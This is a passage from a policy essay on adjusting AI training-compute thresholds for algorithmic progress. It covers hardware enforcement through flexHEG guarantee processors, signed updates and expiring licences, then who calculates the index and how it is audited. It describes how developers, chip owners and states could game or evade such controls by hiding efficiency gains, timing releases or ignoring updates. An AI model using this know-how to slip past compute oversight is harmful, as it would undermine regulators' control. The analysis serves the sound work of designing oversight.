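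Congress considered cutting the yearly increases by law but did not. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces the CPI, made the corrections itself. In January 1999 it adopted a formula that allows for some substitution within categories, such as between types of apple, which lowered measured inflation by about 0.2 points a year. In 2002 it began publishing a second index, the chained CPI, which also allows for substitution between categories, such as beef and chicken. Congress moved the tax brackets to the chained index from 2018. Social Security still uses the older type of index because switching would reduce future pensions.

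The statisticians could improve the measurement without a vote, but the choice of index for the law remained political, and legislators have only partly settled it 30 years later. The government also did not recalculate pensions it had already paid. An AI developer that had obeyed an overly strict threshold for several years would likewise be unlikely to recover its costs.

An error of 1.1 percentage points a year in the CPI, large enough to trouble Congress, adds up to about 12% after ten years. If a law assumed that algorithms improve 10× a year when they actually improve 3×, its AI compute threshold would be off by a factor of about 3.3 after one year. The CPI error would take about 110 years to grow that large.

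## How an AI chip would apply a limit that changes

People apply all the thresholds described so far. A developer adds up its training compute, compares the total with the number in the law and tells a regulator. The flexHEG devices mentioned in the discussion of treaties would let AI chips do the adding and comparing, and could make them stop a training run that reached the limit. The chips would then need an update each time the limit changed.

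The idea comes from David Dalrymple, known as davidad, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The agency commissioned three reports on it, published in April 2025. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives an overview, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers the engineering. The third, on agreements between states, is the Aarne and Petrie report discussed earlier.

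### The parts of the device

The guarantee processor is a small computer that sits between the AI chip and everything outside it. It monitors the data and instructions going in and out, records the chip's work and can block operations that break the current rules. Petrie and Aarne want its design to be open source, so that governments that had no part in building it can check it for hidden controls.

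A sealed enclosure with sensors surrounds both the AI chip and the guarantee processor. If someone tries to open it, the device erases its secret keys and can permanently disable the AI chip. Companies already sell enclosures like this for small cryptographic processors, but one built for an Nvidia B200 chip would have to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat.

The rules are a program, and the compute limit is one of its settings. The guarantee processor accepts a new version of the program only if it carries enough valid digital signatures. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The manufacturer might install the public keys of five governments and set the processor to accept any update that four of them have signed.

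Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring different numbers of signatures for different changes. Replacing the whole program might take a supermajority, while changing one setting within a fixed range might take a smaller majority. For example, a treaty could let any three of the five governments set the limit anywhere between 10^24 and 10^25 operations, but require four to set it outside that range.

### Adding up one run across many chips

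A large training run uses thousands of chips, and none of them performs enough operations to reach the limit alone, so the guarantee processors have to keep a joint count. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, each processor starts with a new identity number and a count of zero. Whenever its chip sends data to another, the processor attaches a log of every chip that has contributed to that data and how many operations each performed. The receiving processor adds any new chips to its own log and keeps the higher count for chips already listed.

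Separate entries for each chip prevent double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, A's log would list 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000.

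The log for a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, which is little compared with the gigabytes that chips in a cluster normally exchange. To enforce a limit, the processor adds up the entries in the log and blocks any operation that would push the total over it. The processor can also sign a statement that training a model took fewer than a given number of operations, without revealing the exact number or anything else about the training.

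### How far the technology is from use

No chip can do all this yet. In April 2026 Ansari assessed 20 ways of governing AI through hardware, and rated counting operations on the chip, flexHEG's verifiable statements and hardware-enforced licences as still needing research and development, meaning they were technically plausible but lacked working prototypes. Ansari gave the lowest rating, "speculative", to requiring several governments to sign before a training run could start.

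Nvidia's H100 already has some of the necessary features. It counts its operations and checks the signature on its firmware (its built-in software), but Nvidia designed the counters to find faults, not to resist tampering by the chip's owner. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes work on a demonstration device made from ordinary parts for less than $5,000, which was not meant to meet all the security requirements.

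Ansari cites an estimate that the chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and about 4 more years to spread widely enough. If the leading chip companies had started in April 2026, the chips would be widespread enough some time between late 2031 and spring 2034. Petrie and Aarne thought that firmware changes or parts added to existing chips could be ready in two to four years, if they proved easy to integrate. They estimated that it would be 3.7 to 7.9 years before new chips with built-in devices replaced older ones in frontier development. They had hoped for large-scale use by 2027, which no longer looks achievable. AI systems may speed up the programming, but factories still have to make the chips and owners have to replace the old ones.

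The long wait is a reason to make the limit adjustable. If algorithms improve 3× a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls about 420-fold in five and a half years and about 6,600-fold in eight. If engineers fixed the limit in the first design, it would be useless by the time most data centres had the device.

### Three ways to deliver a new number

The manufacturer could store a formula in the chip. The guarantee processor would hold a starting limit, a yearly rate and a start date, and would use a trusted clock to calculate the current limit. Petrie and Aarne's requirements already include general-purpose logic and accurate timekeeping. The clock would have to keep running when the chip was off, but it would not need to be very precise, since a limit that falls to a third of its value each year changes by only 0.3% a day.

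A formula stored on the chip lowers the limit without anyone having to act, so no government or company can stop the reductions by delaying. But the reductions also continue if the rate is wrong or everyone has lost interest. If the limit falls by a factor of three each year, it drops from 10^25 operations to 10^22 in a little over six years, and 16 H100s can perform that many in about a week. The chip cannot measure algorithmic progress or the size of the world's largest training run, so a stored formula can use only a constant rate. Any index that officials recalculate has to be sent to the chip.

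The approvers could agree on a value for that index and sign it, and each owner would then install the signed value. If the approvers failed to agree, the old limit would stay in force. Owners would willingly install a higher limit but would have good reason to ignore a lower one. As Aarne and Petrie point out, voluntary updates in effect allow rules only to become more permissive. Signed values would therefore be enough for a frontier-linked limit that rises, but an efficiency-linked limit that falls would also need some way to make owners install it.

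An expiring licence can require an owner to install a new limit to keep the chip working. Like the expiring rules described earlier, it stops the chip unless somebody renews it, and it names the oldest version of the rules that the chip may use. Governments could not rely on a command to stop, because the owner decides which messages reach the chip, whereas a chip that needs a licence stops if no renewal arrives. *Resourced Authority* (2026), which applies a similar design to AI agents already in use, separates the slow process of signing a licence from the fast checks on the chip, so the chip never has to contact the authority while it is working. Owners can deliver licences by hand to a data centre with no internet connection.

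The length of the licence determines how late a new limit can take effect. If a licence lasts three months and algorithms improve 3× a year, a limit that was right when the approvers signed it may be 1.3 times as high as it should be by the time it takes effect on the last chip. Monthly licences would reduce that to 1.1 times, but owners would have to renew them more often. Aarne and Petrie would start with licences of about a month, so that engineers could correct early faults quickly, and lengthen them as the software became more reliable.

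| Method | Who must act for the limit to change | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Stored formula | Nobody | The limit keeps moving at the original rate |
| Signed value | Enough approvers sign, and each owner installs the value | The old limit stays |
| Expiring licence | Enough approvers sign for each period, and each owner installs the licence and the rules it requires | The chip stops, slows down or falls back on a stricter set of permanent rules |

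Slowing a chip down can be nearly as severe as stopping it. One licensing proposal that Ansari describes would cut a chip's performance to 1% of normal when its licence expired.

A chip could combine the three methods by following a stored formula by default, accepting a signed value that overrides it for a limited time, and needing a licence only to confirm that its software is current. If the approvers disagreed about the limit, the chip would keep applying the formula as long as they still signed the licences. This seems better than any single method because such a disagreement would not shut down data centres or stop the limit from changing.

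### Updates within minutes

In *flexHEG*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Davidad proposed much faster updates. A cryptographic procedure would let the governing authority change the rules "every 10 minutes maybe", so that it could respond to an AI emergency. Signed rules could reach even isolated computers over a link that lets data in but not out. Owners could see the policies that restricted their chips, and the authority would have no secret way to shut anyone down.

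Algorithmic progress is too slow to justify updating the rules within ten minutes. At 3× a year, the compute needed for a capability falls by about 0.002% in that time. Updates that fast would be useful mainly in an emergency. But an owner can keep running chips under the old rules until they expire, so a new rule is certain to apply everywhere within ten minutes only if every set of rules expires that quickly. Any longer break in the supply of signed rules would then stop every chip. With monthly licences, a broken link would do little harm, but an emergency rule might take a month to apply to an unwilling owner's chips.

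Davidad also wanted the procedure to be updatable, with "a quorum to change the quorum". This would let one country or a few start the system and admit others later without making new chips. The power to change the procedure needs more protection than the power to change the limit. If any three of five governments could do both, three could remove the other two. Requiring all five to approve changes to the procedure would prevent that, but any one government could then block such changes.

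The last part of the proposal would let an update permanently rule out certain future policies, so that governments could make promises they could not later break. Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, judged this infeasible for at least the first versions. Engineers would have to define exactly what later rules may not do and put that definition in firmware that nobody could change, even to correct a mistake. For a compute limit, the promise could be simple, such as never to lower the limit below 10^23 operations. But if a dangerous capability later needed only 10^22 operations, the chips could not be updated to stop it.

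### A limit that falls during a training run

Suppose a developer has approval for a run of 9 × 10^24 operations under a limit of 10^25. It has performed half of them, 4.5 × 10^24, when the limit falls to 5 × 10^24. At the price assumed earlier, $300 million for 10^26 operations, it has spent $13.5 million of a planned $27 million. The run takes four months at a steady speed, so two months remain.

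If the new limit applies immediately, the guarantee processors let the run continue for about another week and block it at 5 × 10^24 operations, 56% of the way through. The developer keeps an unfinished model, which is probably worse than one planned for that size from the start, because developers adjust the training settings over the whole run. The benefit is that nobody trains a model above the new limit.

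The chips can let the run finish under the old limit only if they can distinguish it from new runs. Petrie and colleagues describe approvals that an authority signs for one specific training run. Such an approval could specify the run, its maximum size and an end date, so that a later change to the general limit would not affect it. The finished model would have used 1.8 times the compute allowed by the new limit.

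Whether that matters depends on why the limit fell. If algorithms have improved but this run still uses the methods it started with, the model will be no more capable than the one officials approved. But if new tests show that models of this size are dangerous, finishing the run would produce the kind of model the new limit is meant to prevent.

To give notice, the approvers sign the new limit now with a later start date, and each chip switches when its clock reaches that date. Two months' notice would be enough for this developer. Erben and colleagues estimate that a typical run lasts two to six months, so protecting every run would take about six months' notice. Officials would have to set the limit for the later date, as the Commission would with a delegated act. Other developers could also use the notice period to start large runs. The approvers could prevent this by applying the new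 limit immediately to new runs and delaying it only for runs already under way.

A stored formula gives the longest notice, but it still needs a rule for runs in progress. A limit that falls by a factor of three each year drops from 10^25 to 6.9 × 10^24 in four months, so even a routine decline would stop this run before it finished. Letting each run keep the limit from its starting date, as suggested earlier for laws, would prevent this. That is probably the best rule for updates that only follow algorithmic progress, with immediate stops reserved for new evidence of danger.

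### The cost of a wrong number

A company that crosses the EU's threshold can argue for an exception and keep training while officials consider the case. A guarantee processor compares the run's compute with the limit and blocks the next operation if the run is over it. If the limit is too low, a harmless run stays blocked, whatever the developer's explanation, until someone with the right keys signs an exception.

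Suppose a stored formula starts at 10^25 operations and assumes progress of 10× a year, when the true rate is 3×. After one year the limit is 10^24, although it should be 3.3 × 10^24. Developers with training runs between those two figures would file some unnecessary paperwork under a reporting law, but chip enforcement would prevent them from finishing the runs at all. Every chip with the device would apply the same wrong limit on the same day, in every country that had joined the agreement.

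One remedy is to treat the limit as the point where a developer needs permission. In a 2024 report, Petrie and colleagues suggest licences that would let trusted owners exceed the default limit. A limit set too low would then delay developers instead of stopping them, although the delay could still be expensive if thousands of chips sat idle while officials decided.

Governments could also use the device only for verification. It would record the operations and sign statements about them but never block anything. This largely avoids the problem of updating the limit, because nobody has to change a number inside the chip. If the limit falls from 10^25 to 5 × 10^24, the developer requests a statement from the device about the new figure, based on the same records. But a government can act only after somebody breaks the limit or refuses to provide a statement. That may be enough for a reporting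 law, whose penalties companies usually want to avoid, but it is a weaker way to enforce a ban on models that could do irreversible harm.

### Chips that would never receive the update

None of these methods would work on a chip without a guarantee processor, because the chip couldn't check a signature, add up the compute used in a training run or refuse an operation. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that a significant share of the world's computing power will remain outside any such system during a long transition, even if every new AI chip includes the necessary hardware.

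Aarne and Petrie propose a census of existing chips, based on the makers' sales records, and hope that owners could send some back to have the device added. The rest would need registration, inspections and the renegotiated limits on cluster size described earlier.

Petrie and Aarne may be too optimistic about how quickly old chips become irrelevant under a falling limit. They estimate that a generation of chips stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor goes on sale, because the largest runs outgrow it. But an efficiency-linked limit is meant to stop a fixed capability. If the compute needed for that capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, it falls 19-fold to 73-fold over the same period, so a much smaller group of old chips could reach it.

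Aarne and Petrie give a reason to worry less about this. The same algorithmic improvements also help the developers with the most compute, who should stay ahead and could use their more capable models to build defences. Aarne and Petrie therefore think governing the moving frontier will probably be enough. This is a reasonable argument for a frontier-linked limit, but it does not hold under a ban that stops the leading developers from building those stronger models. Developers using old chips would then keep getting closer to the banned capability while the defenders' models stayed below the limit.

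## Who would calculate the index and who could check it

Somebody has to calculate a new limit before governments can sign it and send it to chips, and the developers whose training it would restrict hold the best evidence. Outsiders can study published methods and released models, but not the methods companies keep secret or the models they use only internally. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the public and policymakers know little about how developers build most advanced models, especially internal ones. Companies have some legitimate reasons for secrecy, such as protecting trade secrets.

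Few developers publish even basic figures on training compute. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that, of the companies it scored on disclosure, only IBM and Writer had published the compute used in their final training runs. Developers disclosed the least about the models that had probably used the most training compute.

An index based on public information therefore mostly measures progress that the whole field shares. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that a leading company may keep its improvements in algorithms, data or hardware from spreading, and shared progress could then slow substantially. An efficiency-linked threshold would then fall more slowly while that company got more capability out of each permitted operation.

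### What developers gain by hiding or timing results

Suppose a capability needed 10^25 operations in the starting year and the most efficient public model now reaches it with 5 × 10^24. One laboratory can reach it with 2 × 10^24 but has not disclosed this. The index halves the threshold to 5 × 10^24, which lets the laboratory train a model with 2.5 times the effective compute that the law was meant to allow. Not disclosing its method therefore protects the laboratory's trade secrets and also gives it a looser threshold.

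Other companies would want the index to show fast progress. A developer whose models are all far above the threshold loses nothing when it falls, and may be glad to see smaller rivals come under the law. It could make progress look faster by publishing the compute figures for an unusually efficient small model, perhaps a distilled one. It would have a wide range of models to choose from. Mertens and colleagues found that, after allowing for developer and release date, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

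A company can also influence the index by timing its releases. If officials recalculate the index every six months, a company can release an efficient model the day after the cut-off and keep it out of the index for half a year. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, that postpones a 1.7-fold cut in the threshold. A company can also release its most efficient model just before the starting measurement, which lowers the baseline for later models and makes subsequent progress look slower.

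Including or excluding a few models can change the index greatly. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, gives estimates of 16× to 60× a year. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy argued that these estimates depended mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Without those models, the reader expected a result similar to earlier studies. If that means 16× would drop to about 3×, including the two models would change the threshold about 28-fold after two years.

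Companies could manipulate a frontier-linked formula by announcing or concealing very large runs, but these runs are easier to check than efficiency gains. Erben and colleagues report that chips in training usually achieve 20 to 60% of their rated speed. At 40%, a four-month run of 10^28 operations would need about 2.4 million H100s. A company could hardly invent a run that size, or hide one from its chip suppliers and power company, whereas an efficiency gain may consist of a few lines of code.

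If the law fixes a constant rate, later disclosures have no effect, so companies would focus on influencing the rate before legislators adopt it. Governments have similar motives. A state whose companies have the best secret methods benefits from an index that understates progress, because the limit then stays high enough for those methods to give it an advantage.

### Four bodies that could do the calculation

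The ratings in this table are judgements, based on the powers each body has now or would have under existing proposals.

| Body | Access to data | Independence | Acceptability to rival states | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National or EU regulator | Good for companies it regulates | Exposed to ministers and lobbying | Low | Fast, unless each value needs political approval |
| Treaty body's technical staff | Best, if the treaty allows inspections | Depends on the states that appoint them | Highest | Days or weeks, subject to vetoes |
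| Statistical office | Good, if companies must answer | Strong | Low if one state runs it | Regular but fairly slow |
| Median of several institutes | Mostly public data | Depends on who chooses and funds them | Moderate | Fast |

A regulator could start soonest, because the AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models to document their training compute, training time and training process, and to give this information to the AI Office on request. However, a company that reported a very efficient method would be helping to lower its own threshold, and might also attract an investigation, since the AI Office enforces the Act. The Office also has few evaluation staff, and the US and Chinese governments are unlikely to let the EU calculate a limit for their chips.

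A statistical office could promise to use companies' answers only for statistics, which would give them less reason to distort their figures. But an index based on the model that reached a capability with the least compute would be a single company's figure, and publishing it would show competitors how efficient that company had become. The office could instead average the figures from the three or four most efficient developers. That would hide individual results, but the threshold would be slightly too high for the leader.

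The technical staff in the MIRI draft would have far better data than either. Governments would have to submit the code and data for every run above 10^22 operations, and Scher and colleagues would also let the staff ask for copies of the model during training. Those runs are also the right size for measuring efficiency gains, because Gundlach and colleagues found that the gains depend on scale, and the staff would be measuring them just below the draft's ban at 10^24.

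But the draft also has the staff pass everything they learn, unfiltered, to the United States and China. An American company's training code could therefore end up with Chinese officials, and a Chinese company's with American officials. States might accept this under a treaty that had already restricted research on better algorithms, but they would be much less likely to accept it under one that let their companies keep competing.

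Taking the median of several institutes' estimates would limit the damage from a single bad one. Somebody who corrupted one estimate out of five could move the median only as far as a neighbouring honest estimate, and would have to corrupt three to push it outside the range of the honest ones. The protection is weaker if the institutes share data, and many current estimates rely on Epoch AI's figures for training compute. Estimates can also agree by coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three sources that put the halving time of required compute at 8, 6 and 7.5 months, or about 2.8×, 4× and 3× a year. Two measure the efficiency of training, but the third measures the cost of running a finished model, which a threshold on training compute doesn't count.

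Whoever selects the estimates can also move the median. The seven main rates in the earlier comparison range from 1.6× to 60×, with a median of 6×. The two highest come from one study by MIRI, which wants a ban, a fact a rival would certainly point out. If the organisers allow only one estimate per study and drop the 60×, the median falls to 4.5×, and the threshold after two years is 1.8 times as high as with all seven rates.

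A statistical office with power to compel answers looks like the best choice to calculate the index for a domestic reporting law, and institutes could check it by publishing their own estimates. Joint technical staff are more realistic for a treaty between rivals. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to run independent verification efforts in any case, and each country could recalculate the index from the same files.

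### What an audit could include

Publishing the data and code is the easiest safeguard. Anson Ho acknowledges in his review for Epoch AI that Parker Whitfill found a bug in the code behind the familiar 3× estimate. Fixing it barely changed the result, but no outsider could have found it if the code had been secret.

Auditors also need to check the compute figures that go into the index. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report training compute by both the hardware method and the model method, which usually agree to within a factor of two. Officials could make a third estimate from electricity use. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence that a company had broken the reporting rules. A tenfold margin may be adequate for enforcement, but it is much too loose for an index, since a company could misstate its compute fivefold without being flagged,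 which is equivalent to about a year and a half of progress at 3× a year.

Erben and colleagues also suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. The company could have a better algorithm, or it could have left part of the training run out of its report, and auditors would have to examine the method itself to tell which.

An authority could test methods independently with reference runs. It would keep one old training recipe and dataset unchanged. Each year it would train a model with the newest public methods until the model matched the old recipe's results, then compare how many operations each needed. The public competition that Gundlach analysed already does something similar for one small model. Gundlach found that savings in operations closely tracked savings in running time, so even just timing the runs gives a useful check.

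Reference runs at a single small size would miss methods that help mainly at large scale, so the authority should repeat the runs at several sizes. The runs also leave out secret methods, so their result is best treated as a minimum. If public methods alone improve efficiency threefold at a given scale, an index showing twofold progress at that scale is too low.

Ablation studies, which remove one improvement at a time, would show where the gains came from. Erben and colleagues raised the idea of authorities paying for their own studies, but warn that experiments at frontier scale are prohibitively expensive. Suppose a study trains one model with every improvement and nine more that each lack a different one. At the price assumed earlier, $300 million for 10^26 operations, the ten runs would cost $3 million at 10^23 operations each, $300 million at 10^25 and $3 billion at 10^26. A public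 authority could plausibly afford the $3 million study every year, but it would then have to extrapolate the results to the frontier or ask developers for their own.

Developers run such experiments for their own purposes, so confidential access to their records might be the most informative part of an audit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) described two techniques that could help. Inspectors could re-run part of a declared training job in a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak it, or they could use a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. An index office could adapt either technique so that it received a developer's efficiency ratio but not the method behind it. However, Scher and Thiergart thought a mutually trusted data centre would be hard to achieve,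 and they doubted that the chips of the time could resist attack by a determined state. They thought interviews and whistleblower programmes were likely to be effective, and these would also help to uncover results that a company had left out of its records.

The last part of an audit is a right to challenge the result. Under the MIRI draft's general procedure for disputes, a state has 36 hours to acknowledge another state's concern and five days to answer it. For an index, developers and outside researchers should also be able to object. The rules must specify which threshold applies while an objection is pending. If the old threshold stays in force, anyone who dislikes a cut can object just to delay it. Applying the new one at once removes that incentive but harms developers if the objection turns out to be right. A short deadline for deciding objections limits the damage in both cases.

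### Choosing the method, calculating the value and releasing it

Under an ordinary law, one body usually chooses the method for an index, another calculates its value and a third applies it. Congress chose the formula for merger thresholds, for example, and government statisticians supply the income figures. Chip enforcement could give all three jobs to whoever signs an update, because the same file can include a new method and a new number.

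Choosing the method may matter most. Ho and colleagues estimated progress in three ways in one paper and got central estimates of 6×, 10× and 20× a year. Someone who chose among them after seeing the results could change the limit 11-fold after two years without changing any data.

The body that calculates the value has less freedom, but it still decides which models to include and what to assume about missing compute figures. The signers control when the value is released, so they can withhold a correct value or time its release to do the most harm to someone's training run.

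A state with all three powers could wait until a rival was halfway through a large run, switch to the method that gave the lowest threshold, and sign the result the same day. If the data were secret, the rival could not show whether the new threshold was a real measurement or an attack. A chip maker would be tempted to raise the threshold, since customers have more reason to buy chips if they can train larger models. A company that made chips and trained models could set the threshold just above the compute needed for its own next run.

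Choosing the method, calculating the index and approving the result would be safer if different bodies did them. The legislature or the treaty's members would choose the method and could change it only with notice. A technical office with no say over the method would calculate the value and publish enough information for others to repeat the calculation. Several governments would check that the value followed from the agreed method before signing it. They could reject a mistake in the arithmetic but could not substitute a number they preferred.

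A government could still refuse to sign a correct value, so the chips would need a default, such as a stored formula. Governments could also sign one value openly and another in secret for their own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each government's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers every update it signs, which might prevent a government from signing two conflicting updates for the same period. They leave the details to further research.

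### Who pays when the index is wrong

Suppose a threshold starts at 10^25 operations and the index assumes that algorithms improve 3× a year when they actually improve 10×. After two years the threshold is 1.1 × 10^24 when it should be 10^23, so a developer can legally train a model with about 11 times the effective compute that the original threshold allowed.

If the threshold in a reporting law is set too high, officials learn about some capable models late or not at all, but they can correct the threshold and ask for the missing reports. Under a ban, the same error puts the public at risk, including people in countries that had no say in the index. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, so they are easy to copy, and no government could be sure that another had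 deleted every copy. Barnett considers the development of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse.

If the index instead assumes 10× and the true rate is 3×, the threshold falls to 10^23, 11 times lower than the correct 1.1 × 10^24. The law then covers or blocks runs between those sizes for no good reason. At the assumed price, these runs cost between $300,000 and $3.3 million. The error hardly affects the leading companies, because their runs are far above both thresholds. It mainly harms universities, start-ups and the people who would have used their models.

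Koopmanschap and Barten point out that as a threshold falls, more people can break an agreement and enforcement gets more expensive. On the MIRI draft's assumptions about chips, performing 1.1 × 10^24 operations in ten weeks would take about 180 H100s, while performing 10^23 would take only 16. Inspectors would have to look for clusters about a tenth of the size, with no gain in safety.

People are also likely to notice a threshold that is too low sooner than one that is too high. A developer whose run is blocked will complain at once and can show its test results. If the threshold is too high, the developers who know it are the ones who benefit. An index office that corrected its figures only in response to complaints would therefore gradually end up with thresholds that were too high. This is a good reason to pay for reference runs and audits even when nobody is complaining.

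### A formula with limits

The following design combines several safeguards. The idea of an emergency procedure comes from Erben and colleagues, the thirty-day limit on emergency changes from the MIRI draft, and expiring rules from Aarne and Petrie. The combination, the step limit, the trigger for a review and all the numbers are the author's own and are only illustrative.

- Every six months the index office updates the threshold, which can rise or fall by at most a factor of 2.
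- If an independent estimate using the same definition of progress implies a threshold more than three times higher or lower than the index does, a separate panel reviews the evidence. It reports by the next update and can set a value outside the step limit.
- Officials outside the index office can lower the threshold at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the legislature or the treaty's council confirms it.
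- The method expires after four years unless legislators or states renew it.

The table tests the design on both errors, assuming that the independent estimate is right and that the panel accepts it.

| Months | Index 3×, true rate 10×: formula alone | Same error: mixed design | Index 10×, true rate 3×: formula alone | Same error: mixed design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.8 times too high | 1.8 times too high | 1.8 times too low | 1.2 times too low |
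| 12 | 3.3 times too high | 3.3 times too high, review starts | 3.3 times too low | 1.3 times too low, review starts |
| 18 | 6.1 times too high | Correct | 6.1 times too low | Correct |
| 24 | 11 times too high | 1.6 times too high | 11 times too low | Correct |

The step limit favours developers. If the index exaggerates progress, the limit prevents most of the unnecessary fall in the threshold, even before the review begins. It doesn't help when the index understates progress, because the threshold is then already falling too slowly, and it slows the correction after the review. A true rate of 10× a year calls for cutting the threshold by a factor of 3.2 every six months, but the limit allows only a factor of 2. The panel would therefore need the power to change the step limit as well as the threshold. A treaty banning dangerous training might apply the limit only to increases in the threshold,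 although a single misleading model could then cause a very large cut.

Emergency cuts would also expire too soon. A cut would last thirty days, but the review in the first example lasts six months, during which the threshold goes from 3.3 to about 6 times too high. It would be better to let an emergency change stand until the review ends, with a firm deadline so that officials could not keep it in force by delaying the panel.

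The review process depends on an independent estimate that is better than the index. If the evidence of faster progress is a company secret, no review starts and the threshold is still 11 times too high after two years. But if officials accepted every published estimate as grounds for a review, reviews would never stop, because the lowest and highest current estimates of progress, 1.6× and 60× a year, imply thresholds that differ sixfold after six months. The trigger therefore has to compare estimates of the same kind of progress, and the independent estimators need the same confidential data as the index office.

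Expiry forces governments to reconsider the method, but the law must specify what happens if they can't agree. A reporting law could keep the last threshold in force. Under a ban, that would reward whoever wanted a looser limit, so the threshold should keep falling at the last rate the panel approved until the members agree on a new method.
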